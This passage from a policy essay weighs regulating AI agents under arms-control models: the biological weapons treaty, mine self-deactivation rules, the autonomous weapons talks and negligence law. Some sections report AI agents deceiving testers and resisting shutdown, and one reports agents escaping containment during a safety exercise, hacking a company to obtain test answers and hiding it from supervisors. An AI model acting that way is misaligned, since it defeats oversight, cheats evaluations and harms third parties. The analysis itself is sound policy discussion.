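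Better scoring would not settle every dispute, because states also disagree about what the BWC covers. Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft in 1996, and in the meetings that followed, Denmark and the Netherlands said the BWC does not cover insects. In 2022 Russia told the Security Council that it had found American-backed biological weapons programmes in Ukraine. Other governments rejected the claim and accused Russia of using the treaty to spread disinformation. The criterion's broad wording lets it keep up with new science, but also makes it easy to bring an accusation.

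## The case for regulating AI agents like chemical and biological weapons

The general purpose criterion banned poisons and germs that nobody had yet made, which is a large part of its appeal to people who worry about AI agents. The argument for applying it to agents comes in pieces from several writers, and few of them would accept the whole of it. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. The people who release some AI agents cannot bound what those agents will do.
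2. The harm from such an agent may cross borders, and nobody may be able to undo it.
3. Any list of forbidden models, or any fixed technical threshold, goes out of date within months.
4. States should therefore forbid the development and possession of these agents, and not only their harmful use.
5. States should define the forbidden agents by purpose and justification, so that the ban also covers systems that nobody has built yet.
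6. An international body should verify that states comply.

### Agents that their makers cannot test

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) makes the most direct argument for the first premise. It discusses long-term planning agents, which choose their actions by how well those actions serve a goal over a long period. If a developer trains such an agent to earn as much reward as possible, people can still interrupt the reward, for instance by switching the agent off. A capable enough agent therefore earns more reward if it deceives them or takes away their control.

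Testing is unlikely to reveal dangerous behaviour, because a capable agent may recognise a test and behave well until it ends. A test realistic enough to draw out the behaviour would also give the agent a real chance to do damage. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers "should not be permitted to build" sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them.

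The argument depends heavily on what counts as "sufficiently capable". The argument does not apply to an agent that spends three days rearranging a physiotherapist's appointments, because that agent has little to gain by resisting her.

A more recent incident fits the worry about testing, since a safety test harmed an outside company. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to their assignment. The agents tried to hide what they were doing and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions. The incident is weaker evidence that these agents could not have been contained, since a better-sealed test might have held them.

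### Harm that crosses borders

An agent rented in one country can act on computers in another within seconds, and its owner cannot take back data that it has already leaked. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues warned in *Science* in 2024 of a more extreme harm, "an irreversible loss of human control" over autonomous AI systems. The American senator Bernie Sanders has compared the possible scale of an AI catastrophe to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster or a global pandemic, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

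The comparison with Chernobyl only partly supports the advocates of the chemical and biological weapons model who make it. The fallout crossed borders without anyone directing it, but states did not ban reactors. Within five months they adopted a convention requiring them to notify one another of nuclear accidents. Harm that crosses borders is a good reason for some international rule, but a ban needs a further reason. Supporters of the model have to rely on their first premise, that nobody can reliably contain the agents in question, whereas engineers can generally contain a reactor.

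### Why a list would not last

Regulators who want a clear line for AI have often based it on the amount of computation used to train a model. A common threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic operations a chip performs. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which favours such a threshold, accepts that innovation would "soon render any fixed threshold outdated". It proposes an expert panel that could revise the limit quickly. The panel would have grounds to lower the limit whenever a model matched the previous best on a broad set of tests with less computation.

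The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention update its Schedules in much the same way, and they took more than two years to do so after the Salisbury poisoning. An AI panel would have to move much faster.

*AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences* (2025) objects to these thresholds for a different reason. An agent gets much of its ability from computation it does while running, such as working through possible plans, and a count of training computation leaves this out. The paper proposes regulating agents by how long a sequence of actions they can carry out on their own.

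A ban on models by name would become outdated even faster, because a developer could alter a named model and say that it is a different one. A purpose test has no numbers or names to update, but somebody has to judge each case.

### Why possession, and why a treaty

A ban on harmful use can be enforced only after someone breaks it. That is late for an agent that can escape during testing or be copied by a thief. Supporters therefore want to ban possession as well, as the BWC did after the Geneva Protocol banned only use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* goes further and proposes making dangerous development "logistically and technically infeasible" as well as illegal.

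One argument for a binding rule is that companies can abandon voluntary ones. *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (Sofi, 2026) describes how the AI company Anthropic dropped a pledge from its safety policy in February 2026. Earlier versions had committed the company to pause development if it could not show adequate safety measures before its models crossed a capability threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

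A government might well say the same about another government. Congressman Greg Casar, who wrote the American ban bill with Sanders, has heard this objection from people in the technology industry, some of whom oppose a mandatory pause in the United States unless other countries agree to one. The objection is fair, and it is an argument for a treaty.

### Writers who invoke the chemical and biological treaties

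*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* makes the fullest use of the CWC. It ranks the convention and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as the "strongest precedents" for AI rules that need enforceable commitments and inspections, and then maps the CWC onto computing part by part:

- advanced chips take the place of precursor chemicals, so governments would register them and track their sale;
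- owners of data centres would declare them, as chemical companies declare their plants;
- a new oversight body would do the work of the OPCW;
- a state that suspected a breach could ask for a challenge inspection, a surprise visit to a facility in another country.

All of this comes from the CWC's verification system, not its general purpose criterion. The proposed trigger is the amount of computation, so training runs of the same size would count alike whether they were for cancer research or sabotage. The paper also claims that chemical weapons "themselves are not dual-use" and that only their ingredients and factories are, but chlorine is a counterexample. Running a trained model takes far less computing power than training one, so a state could stay within the limits on training and still deploy a great many agents.

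The other writers who mention these treaties borrow less from them. In the conference paper *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz find "valuable precedents" in the control of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including ways to separate permitted from prohibited uses of dual-use technology. But they argue almost entirely from nuclear arms control, saying that it has the longest record of verifiable agreements between rival superpowers and that using several analogies would fragment the argument. They deal only with military AI, and they report three differences that make any such treaty harder: private companies lead the development of AI, software needs no large plant, and the technology changes while diplomats are still negotiating.

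Kritski and Almeida invoke the BWC in a Tech Policy Press commentary but do not propose its wording for AI. They draw on the philosopher Hans Jonas's idea that people can identify the evils they must avoid more easily than the goods they hope to achieve. The CWC's negotiators did the opposite, in a sense, by listing the acceptable purposes, which were few and familiar.

Sofi would use the existing institutions rather than create new ones like them. AI companies would have to submit their tests of whether a model helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to an outside body with the expertise to assess them. They would also have formal channels to the OPCW, which has 193 member states but currently has no authority over AI companies. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, share the concern, since a laboratory's decision to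 release a model can affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction. Both proposals treat AI as a possible route to a chemical weapon, so they would not cover an agent that wrecked a power grid.

### Proposals for a ban that do not use the model

Cohen and colleagues' argument does not depend on the chemical or biological weapons treaties, but their rule is closer in form to the BWC than most of the proposals that cite it, because it forbids building the agents it covers. Governments have mostly taken a different approach since 2024. California and the European Union now require developers of the most advanced models to publish their plans for managing risk, and a similar New York law takes effect in 2027. In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of such models and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch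 government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Cohen and colleagues are right, testing is least informative for the agents that matter most.

Some legislators have come closer to what they asked for. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in both Britain and the United States. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the American bill of that name would permanently prohibit AI systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, as well as systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules.

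A further clause bans systems that are not yet superintelligent. It concerns "superintelligence precursor characteristics", meaning traits that "could lead to" superintelligence, and nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed even one. The six listed traits include the capacity to:

- automate or greatly accelerate AI research;
- get round restrictions in order to hack into computers;
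- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

This clause uses verbs similar to those in the BWC but applies a different test. The CWC lets a factory keep a chemical precursor for a permitted purpose. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used to make both mustard gas and ballpoint ink. The bill's clause, as the press has described it, depends on what a system can do, regardless of its owner's purpose.

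Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile commentary, points out that the bill would outlaw products people now use, because the sponsors' own press release said that today's models can already hack into computers and automate research. This criticism is strong. Reason's complaint that the bill bans systems for what they could do, not for harm they have done, is less persuasive, because the BWC treats an unexplained stock of anthrax the same way.

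The bill has not become law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that employees of several leading AI companies supported it, but that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress in September 2026. In November, Casar called a narrower "skinny bill" a priority for the new Congress. It would cover only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, and he thought it might win some Republican votes.

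The Global Call for AI Red Lines is broader and vaguer. More than 200 public figures and 70 organisations launched it at the UN General Assembly in September 2025. They asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 to enforceable bans on certain AI behaviours and uses. Their suggestions included keeping AI out of nuclear command and forbidding systems that copy themselves without human control. The organisers cited the BWC to show that governments hostile to each other can reach such agreements. However, red lines forbid particular acts, whereas the general purpose criterion starts from permitted purposes.

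Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still asking states to develop a multilateral framework within a year (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He wanted independent evaluation of powerful systems and openness about serious incidents and near misses, which is closer to what states did after Chernobyl than to a prohibition.

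Red lines still have support within the UN, and its human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for them that September, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). The same month, however, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) quotes him as promising to encourage the technology, "not rein it in". An agreement without the United States, home to OpenAI and Anthropic, would leave out many of the agents it was meant to cover.

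### An illustrative Article I for AI agents

None of these proposals contains a general purpose criterion for agents. The text below adapts Article I of the BWC to show what one might look like.

> *This text is an illustration that no government or organisation has proposed.*
>
> Each State Party undertakes never in any circumstances to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire or retain:
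>
> (1) AI agents, whatever their origin or method of production, with levels of autonomy, access, scale or running time that have no justification for a stated protective or other peaceful purpose;
>
> (2) software, equipment or services designed to use such agents for hostile purposes or in armed conflict.

Under "never in any circumstances", a government could not build a forbidden agent because a rival had built one first.

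The verbs that follow cover an agent's life before anyone uses it, but some suit software better than others. A germ weapon goes from the laboratory to the factory, whereas a developer who finishes training a model already has a working product and can copy it almost for free. "Stockpile" adds little, since one stored copy can supply any number of others. "Retain" would matter a lot, because it would oblige states to delete forbidden agents they already had. The BWC gave its parties nine months to destroy their weapons. "Research" is missing from the verbs, as it is from the BWC, and the omission would be a bigger problem for AI agents. Scientists can study plague bacteria found in nature, but they usually have to build a new kind of agent to study it.

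The phrase "whatever their origin or method of production" would cover an AI agent that another AI system wrote or that a hobbyist built from a free model.

The phrase "of types and in quantities" in the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) needs the most rewriting, because a count of programs is not very informative. Its replacement uses autonomy, access (the agent's tools and permissions), running time and scale (the number of copies running at once, including any agents the first one starts).

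Suppose a bank uses an agent to search its own network for security holes. The task justifies deep access to the bank's systems, perhaps a dozen copies of the agent, and a weekend of running time, but not access to other companies' networks or copies that are still running in March when the search ended in January. An outsider who knew the task could notice either excess without knowing the bank's motives.

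The wording "that have no justification" comes from the BWC rather than the CWC, which uses "intended for purposes not prohibited". Under an intention test, the owner of an agent far more powerful than it needs to be would comply as long as she meant well, whereas a justification test would require her to explain why the agent needs that much power. Supporters can hope that this would cover some accidental harm, although the BWC's drafters had hostile programmes in mind.

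The requirement that an agent's purpose be stated goes beyond the BWC, which doesn't require a laboratory to announce its purpose beforehand. An inspector can work out a good deal about a laboratory's purpose from the contents of its freezers, but there may be nothing to compare an agent's powers with unless the deployer has recorded its task. This is difficult for general assistants, which sellers advertise for whatever the customer wants. A seller could hardly state one purpose, so the duty would probably have to fall on each customer who gives the assistant a job, or on the seller for any powers beyond a basic set.

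"Protective or other peaceful purpose" shortens the BWC's wording, which also includes disease prevention. Keeping "protective" would give the new treaty the same problem the BWC has with defensive research.

The word "such" limits the second paragraph to agents that fail the first paragraph's test, but that test permits only peaceful purposes. An army's agent for ordering spare parts might fail it during a war. A serious draft would need an exemption like the one the CWC makes for military uses that do not depend on toxicity.

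Supporters of an agent treaty would have to model its inspections on those of the CWC. Thresholds for training computation, number of copies or running time could then determine which agents are inspected, as the CWC's Schedules do for chemicals. An outdated threshold would weaken the checks without making any forbidden agent legal. Governments would also need domestic laws from the start. Article IV of the BWC obliges each party to prohibit and prevent the banned activities on its territory. Private companies build most AI agents, so nearly all enforcement of an agent treaty would fall under a similar clause.

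## The case for limits on use and design, as with mines and autonomous weapons

A treaty modelled on the BWC would make it illegal to own some AI agents. States have not banned possession of every weapon that can act beyond its user's control. Navies may lay mines, and so may many armies, provided that the mines stop working within a set time or stay inside an area that soldiers fence off and watch. People who prefer this precedent would let companies and governments build and keep agents, but would set in advance how long an agent may run, what it may access and who can stop it.

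### Mines that have to become harmless

In the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 both navies laid contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, off the coast of China. Many broke loose and drifted. At a peace conference in The Hague in 1907, China's delegation said that such mines had killed five or six hundred Chinese civilians. The conference adopted Hague Convention VIII, whose first article forbids navies to lay or use:

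- unanchored contact mines, unless they become harmless at most one hour after whoever laid them loses control of them;
- anchored contact mines that stay live after breaking loose from their moorings;
- torpedoes that stay live after missing their target.

Navies kept their mines and torpedoes but gave up the versions that stayed dangerous after the user's control had ended, so designers had to build in a safeguard before anyone laid a mine. The article covers only contact mines, though. The magnetic mines that Germany dropped in British waters in 1939 were arguably outside its wording, which suggests that a design rule can go out of date just as a list of poisons can.

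Amended Protocol II (1996) to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) limits how long some landmines may stay active. When an army scatters anti-personnel mines from aircraft or artillery, no more than 10% of them may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a back-up, self-deactivation, in which a part the mine needs to work, such as a battery, runs out for good. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still work 120 days after the army lays it.

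If 10% of the mines fail to destroy themselves and the battery outlasts its deadline in 1% of those, one mine in 1,000 can still go off. In a field of 5,000 mines, up to 500 could still be intact after a month, and up to five could still go off after four months. Anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand must meet the same standard, unless the army keeps them inside a marked, fenced area that soldiers monitor.

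Self-destructing mines may fail to destroy themselves much more often in the field than official figures suggest. American forces scattered about 118,000 of them in the 1991 Gulf War. At the Pentagon's claimed failure rate of 0.01%, about a dozen would have remained, but the US General Accounting Office reported in 2002 that one contractor had found nearly 2,000 while clearing a single sector of Kuwait.

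Many governments decided that limits of this kind were not enough, and about 160 states joined the Ottawa Convention of 1997, which bans anti-personnel mines altogether. This is the best historical argument against relying on self-destruct timers. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but they did accept Amended Protocol II. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have since left the Ottawa Convention because Russia's invasion of Ukraine made them want mines again. All five are still bound by the Protocol, so the weaker rule still covers the states most likely to lay mines.

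### A mine rule for AI agents

The three clauses of 1907 translate into software fairly directly. An agent can use passwords or access keys that expire after an hour unless its deployer's system renews them, so that it stops if the deployer goes bankrupt or forgets about it. Keys can be valid only from the computers where the agent is supposed to run, so that they stop working if it moves elsewhere. And an agent can lose its access when it finishes its task or fails at it, so that it doesn't look for something else to do.

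A physiotherapist's agent that is rearranging next Thursday's appointments has no reason to write to patients after that Thursday. Its software could shut down on Friday morning, as a mine destroys itself. Her e-mail provider could also refuse the agent's key from Friday onwards, which is closer to a mine's battery running out. The refusal matters more because it happens outside the agent and does not depend on the agent's cooperation. Cohen and colleagues worried that capable agents might have reasons to avoid being stopped, and a timer inside such an agent would be of little use.

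A regulator could then set a maximum failure rate. A failure might be any action that an agent takes with its old permissions after they were due to end. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one run in 1,000 fails, a tester needs about 3,000 runs without a failure, since an agent that fails one run in 1,000 has about a 5% chance (0.999^3,000) of passing them all. Testing on this scale costs much less for software than for mines.

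But copies of an AI agent share their code, so one fault can affect them all. Mines are made separately, and a bad battery in one is little evidence of a bad battery in the next. If one mine in 1,000 fails to deactivate, about five in a batch of 5,000 will stay live. With 5,000 copies of an agent, a fault in the code that checks the shutdown date may mean a one in 1,000 chance that they all keep running. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, so a sensible rule would also require two shutdown mechanisms from different suppliers, so that one mistake could not disable both.

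An expiry rule would also have to apply the original deadline to every copy and helper an agent starts, or these could keep running after the agent's permission ended. Someone running a free model on their own machine could also remove the timer, much as an army could remove a self-destruct mechanism. This would break the rule, but others could stop the agent remotely only by blocking it from the services it was using.

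### The ICRC's two tiers

A timer limits how long a mine is dangerous, but not whom it kills during that time. An AI agent can do all its damage in the first minute. The law on mines is therefore only a partial guide to regulating agents, and the debate on autonomous weapons adds to it. The two subjects overlap, since the ICRC and *Governing Lethal Autonomous Weapons in a New Era of Military AI* (Al Qubaisi, 2025) both count mines as autonomous weapons.

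The ICRC's two-tier approach begins with prohibitions, including one on autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The reasoning is that a commander has to decide before an attack whether the target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. She can't decide either if she doesn't know what will set the weapon off.

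Whether the user can foresee what an autonomous weapon will do depends on where it operates as much as on the machine. A ship's missile defence can fire without human approval, but it fires at fast objects approaching the ship, over open sea, for the few minutes that the crew leave it switched on. The effects of an equally autonomous drone that hunts for lorries over a city for a week are harder to foresee, because the lorries, the streets and the people near them all change in that time. For weapons that remain legal, the ICRC's second tier of proposed rules therefore limits the targets, duration, area and number of strikes. Each limit removes some of the situations that the user would otherwise have to foresee.

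The most useful idea here for AI agents is to limit what they can access and for how long, because this makes their behavior easier to predict. Nobody can predict what a capable agent will do with a month of open internet access, but many people could predict what it will do if it can only use one calendar until Friday.

The other prohibition covers autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues that it is hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such weapons would not endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. The ICRC also expects the weapons to spread to police forces and armed groups. It wants states to ban systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", a phrase taken almost unchanged from the landmine treaties. But because this ban depends on who the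 target is, it would apply even to a perfectly predictable weapon, so it adds little to an argument about agents that are hard to bound.

### What states had agreed by December 2025

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW for more than a decade, recently in a Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS). The group's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, collects the wording on which it had provisionally reached consensus. The text would prohibit the use of these weapons if their effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law of war requires in the circumstances.

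"Anticipated" is an important addition. Article 51(4)(c) of Additional Protocol I concerns effects that nobody can limit, such as those of plague. With the added word, the December wording also covers a weapon such as a drone with a small warhead, whose effects are quite limited but whose user may have no idea where it will strike.

The measures that follow read in part like an updated mine protocol. States should:

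- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements;
- ensure that the system cannot significantly change its own mission without a person's involvement, including by learning as it goes;
- ensure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it destroys or disables itself;
- keep it within a defined perimeter and use it only against military objects.

Besides limiting use, the December text called on states not to make, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, except in the minimum quantity needed for training and for developing countermeasures. That exception is a narrow version of the general purpose criterion. A regime that limits use and design still needs some rule on possession, and any such rule raises the question, familiar from chemical and biological weapons law, of what a government is really keeping its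 samples for.

### What was left on 4 September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after substantial cuts to the text. NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026), relaying the Washington Post, describes about 15 hours of closed talks in which American and Russian diplomats removed one provision after another. The following week, Austria's delegate complained of "important paragraphs deleted" and of last-minute changes by a few delegations, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

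| Clause | Before the last session | In September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | In the December text and the July 2026 draft | Still in the text on the final evening, as paragraph 32 |
| Human judgement and control | In both | Kept, with measures for exercising it |
| No significant change of mission by the system itself | In the December text | Probably kept, as paragraph 36(d) |
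| Users can understand the weapon's use and likely effects | In the December text | Kept |
| Systems must work in a "predictable" and "reliable" way | In the July draft | Deleted |
| Users must take account of ethical considerations | In the December text | Deleted |
| A person verifies targets that AI identifies | In the draft | Deleted |
| Use only against military objects | In the December text | Gone before August |
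| No targeting of people | Absent | Absent |

The evidence for the first row is a United Nations transcript in which Turkey's delegate, speaking a few hours before adoption, named paragraphs 31, 32 and 34 among those the government could accept as they stood. The chair's summary a week later listed the prohibitions and the requirement of human control among the agreed elements. Neither speaker mentioned the duty to make the weapons capable of deactivation or self-destruction, so it is less certain that this duty survived.

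The main prohibition very probably survived, but the engineering standard that would have given it practical force did not. The ICRC had argued in August that the two belonged together, because the requirements of predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability turned a general ban on indiscriminate weapons into a standard that designers could work to. There was a reasonable argument for rewording the requirements. In another United Nations transcript, one delegation pointed out that the terms have separate technical meanings, and suggested that a system need only be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. But deleting the terms leaves open how predictable and explainable that is.

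Even paragraph 32 may bind states less than it appears to. Turkey recorded its understanding that every "must" in the report reflects obligations a state already has, and noted that it is not a party to Additional Protocol I. The United States is not a party either. Human Rights Watch judged in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report fell short of the progress made in the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

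The report's definition of autonomous weapons goes directly against the chemical and biological model. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the adopted text, which covers weapons and components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target with fatal results, without intervention by the person operating the system. In den Bosch told delegates that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended, and that the group had considered proposals based on purpose but not adopted them. So the diplomats who have spent longest on autonomy rejected a purpose test, at least for deciding which systems their rules cover.

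Regulating by capability is also difficult, as Aurel Sari explains in the same article. In a network of sensors, software and launchers, a different component may find the target each time, so it may not be possible to say beforehand which combination counts as the weapon. AI agents would make this harder because they change tools as they work.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

The report went to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, where 128 states parties decide by consensus. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

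Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed on the last night. He works for Lex International, an organisation that campaigns for a treaty, and is clearly angry, but his account is the most detailed. The majority's proposal for a protocol was weakened to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text on the screen read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both were gone, and states agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the session ended just before five.

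The result is a mandate to continue work in 2027 and 2028, with no decision on whether the outcome will be binding. Guterres had asked in 2023 for a finished treaty by 2026, according to UNODA's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, still called the result a "significant achievement".

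The main governments' positions were these:

- **United States.** It wants voluntary guidelines and holds that the existing law of war is enough. Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported in September that Washington's position had hardened over six months and that it had formally approached at least six governments for support.
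- **Russia.** It told the September meeting that it saw no convincing arguments for additional preventive restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control.
- **China.** It welcomed the experts' report and said that it supported further rules within the CCW, by consensus. In a 2022 paper it had proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly, as lethal systems that nobody can stop once they have started and that evolve on their own, that the ban would affect few weapons anyone wants to build.
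- **European states.** They were divided over how hard to push. Austria, Belgium and Ireland helped lead the call for a treaty, while Britain praised the report and asked for a new mandate that "can command broad support". Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, defended the compromise as a step forward.

Votes outside the CCW suggest how much its consensus rule matters. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly backed further consultations on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. In November 2025 its disarmament committee approved a similar resolution by 156 to 5, but this time the United States joined Russia in voting against. A majority that large could write a treaty outside the CCW, as supporters of a landmine ban did in 1997 after CCW talks disappointed them. Løvold thinks states will now have to do so. The states that build most autonomous weapons would probably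 not join.

If governments cannot agree to negotiate limits on machines that kill people, they are unlikely to accept a ban on owning useful software. Limits on use and design seem more achievable, since both Washington and Moscow have accepted a text containing such limits, though the text is thin. The ICRC is still seeking a stronger one. Its *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on 3 December, again calls for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

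### NotPetya and the test of limited effects

The test in paragraph 32 was written for weapons that kill, but the NotPetya attack shows how it could apply to software. On 27 June 2017, attackers released the malicious code later named NotPetya through the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used for their taxes. The code scrambled a computer's disk and displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not help because the attackers could not restore the data.

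NotPetya spread by itself. It exploited a Windows flaw for which the US National Security Agency had built a tool, and it collected passwords from each infected machine to log in to others. Foreign companies with an office in Ukraine often had one network for the whole world. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers, and the drug maker Merck and a FedEx subsidiary each lost hundreds of millions of dollars. The White House later put the total damage at about $10 billion. In 2018 the United States and Britain blamed the Russian military for the attack, which Washington called "reckless and indiscriminate." Russia denied responsibility.

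The attackers could have anticipated the effects in general terms. They knew that the code would spread through any network it reached and that M.E.Doc's customers included foreign firms, but they could not have known which firms would be affected or what would stop working. They did little to limit the effects. The code had no end date, no cap on the number of machines and no central off switch. Researchers found that a file with a particular name would protect a computer, but somebody had to put the file on each machine.

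NotPetya fails on both counts, and most of its victims were civilian businesses, so it was probably unlawful even without a test of this kind. The comparison with Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, is more informative. Stuxnet damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran around 2010. It also escaped and infected more than 100,000 computers, but it did damage only when it found the particular industrial equipment its makers were targeting, and they had programmed it to stop spreading in June 2012. A reviewer could have checked the limits on targets and duration in the code without knowing the makers' motives. A test based on purpose would have distinguished the two programs much less easily, since both were hostile.

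NotPetya was not an AI agent. Its developers had fixed every step in advance, but they did not foresee how it would spread across networks, even though a patient engineer could have predicted what it would do on any single machine. A reviewer of an AI agent would have to account for changes in both the agent's choices and its surroundings, and so would have to rely far more on limits from outside the agent.

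The September report would not have covered NotPetya in any case, because the report's definition includes only weapons that can engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. There is also a dispute about whether wiping data counts as an attack under the law of war. The ICRC considers an operation that disables a computer during an armed conflict to be an attack, but some governments require physical damage or injury. Applying the test to software would require new wording as well as political will.

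### Agents outside war

A more basic difficulty is that all these rules, like Article 51, belong to the law of armed conflict, while most AI agents are civilian products. A protocol to the CCW would not cover a travel company's agent that books customers on the wrong flight. A purpose-based treaty would at least apply in peacetime, as the BWC and the CWC do.

Supporters can reply that the limits do not need a war to justify them. An expiry date, a key the owner can revoke and a tested failure rate are engineering requirements, and a national regulator could impose them on a travel company now. Singapore's framework already advises companies to set an agent's limits at the planning stage. This reply is good but needs two amendments.

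The numerical limits would have to be stricter for AI agents than for mines. The law of war tolerates some harm to civilians if it is not excessive in relation to the military advantage, but nobody grants a travel company that allowance. A failure rate that is acceptable for a minefield is also too high for a product in mass use. If ten million agents were due to stop on a given day and one in 1,000 failed to, 10,000 would still be running.

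The other amendment concerns who makes the rule. Once a government has written mine-style limits into its product law, ordinary regulators apply them, although the idea came from an arms control treaty. Someone who thinks agents do not belong in arms control could accept nearly everything up to this point. A treaty would then be left to cover mainly the agents that armies and intelligence services use, which domestic regulators seldom get to inspect, and the agents that cross borders.

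Article 3 of Hague Convention VIII required a navy that could no longer watch its mines to announce the danger zones to shipowners and other governments as soon as military needs allowed. A government or company that lost control of an AI agent that crosses borders could owe a similar warning, giving the agent's identity, the systems it can reach and the access keys others should block. That duty would apply without anyone having to prove a purpose or agree on what counts as a weapon.

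## The case for keeping AI agents outside arms control

A duty to warn other governments about a runaway agent belongs in a treaty, but most of the rules that would prevent one are ordinary safety rules. People who would keep agents out of arms control start from this distinction. Most AI agents are civilian products, and the law has long dealt with the unforeseen actions of employees and guard dogs and the unforeseen effects of new medicines. If a guard dog bites a postman, the owner usually has to pay, and the court does not need to determine what the dog intended.

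### Liability without intentions

An AI agent doesn't have intentions in the way a person does, and the person who deployed it may not have intended the harm it caused. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) warn that laws that depend on intention could therefore leave nobody liable. Ayres and Balkin would hold the people behind the agent to an objective standard, which compares their conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, whatever their intentions.

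Ayres and Balkin suggest that a court could presume that an AI program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions. Or, they suggest, the court could ignore intention and examine how much care people took in designing, maintaining and using the program, much as courts already do with careless drivers. A trustee, who owes clients more than ordinary care, would owe them the same care after giving the work to software.

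Suppose the patient whose employer learned of his treatment from the physiotherapist's agent decides to sue. On this approach he could have claims against three parties:

- the physiotherapist, who would answer for the agent much as she would for a receptionist who wrote the same e-mail;
- the company that designed the agent, if a safer design was worth its cost (a rule against writing to addresses that the patient never supplied would have cost very little);
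- the company that hosts the agent for customers, if a reasonable host would have known that it might cause this kind of harm.

He would not have to show that anyone wanted his employer to know. Negligence law can therefore fairly easily handle a case that a purpose-based treaty might miss.

The law often has good reasons to require proof of a guilty mind. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must show that a person who sent threatening messages had some awareness of how others would take them, because a looser rule might frighten people out of lawful speech. Ayres and Balkin reply that a program has no liberty to protect and does not censor itself out of fear. That is true of the program, but a harsh standard could still deter its makers and users and deprive the public of some useful agents. A negligence standard reduces this risk because someone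 who took reasonable care is not liable.

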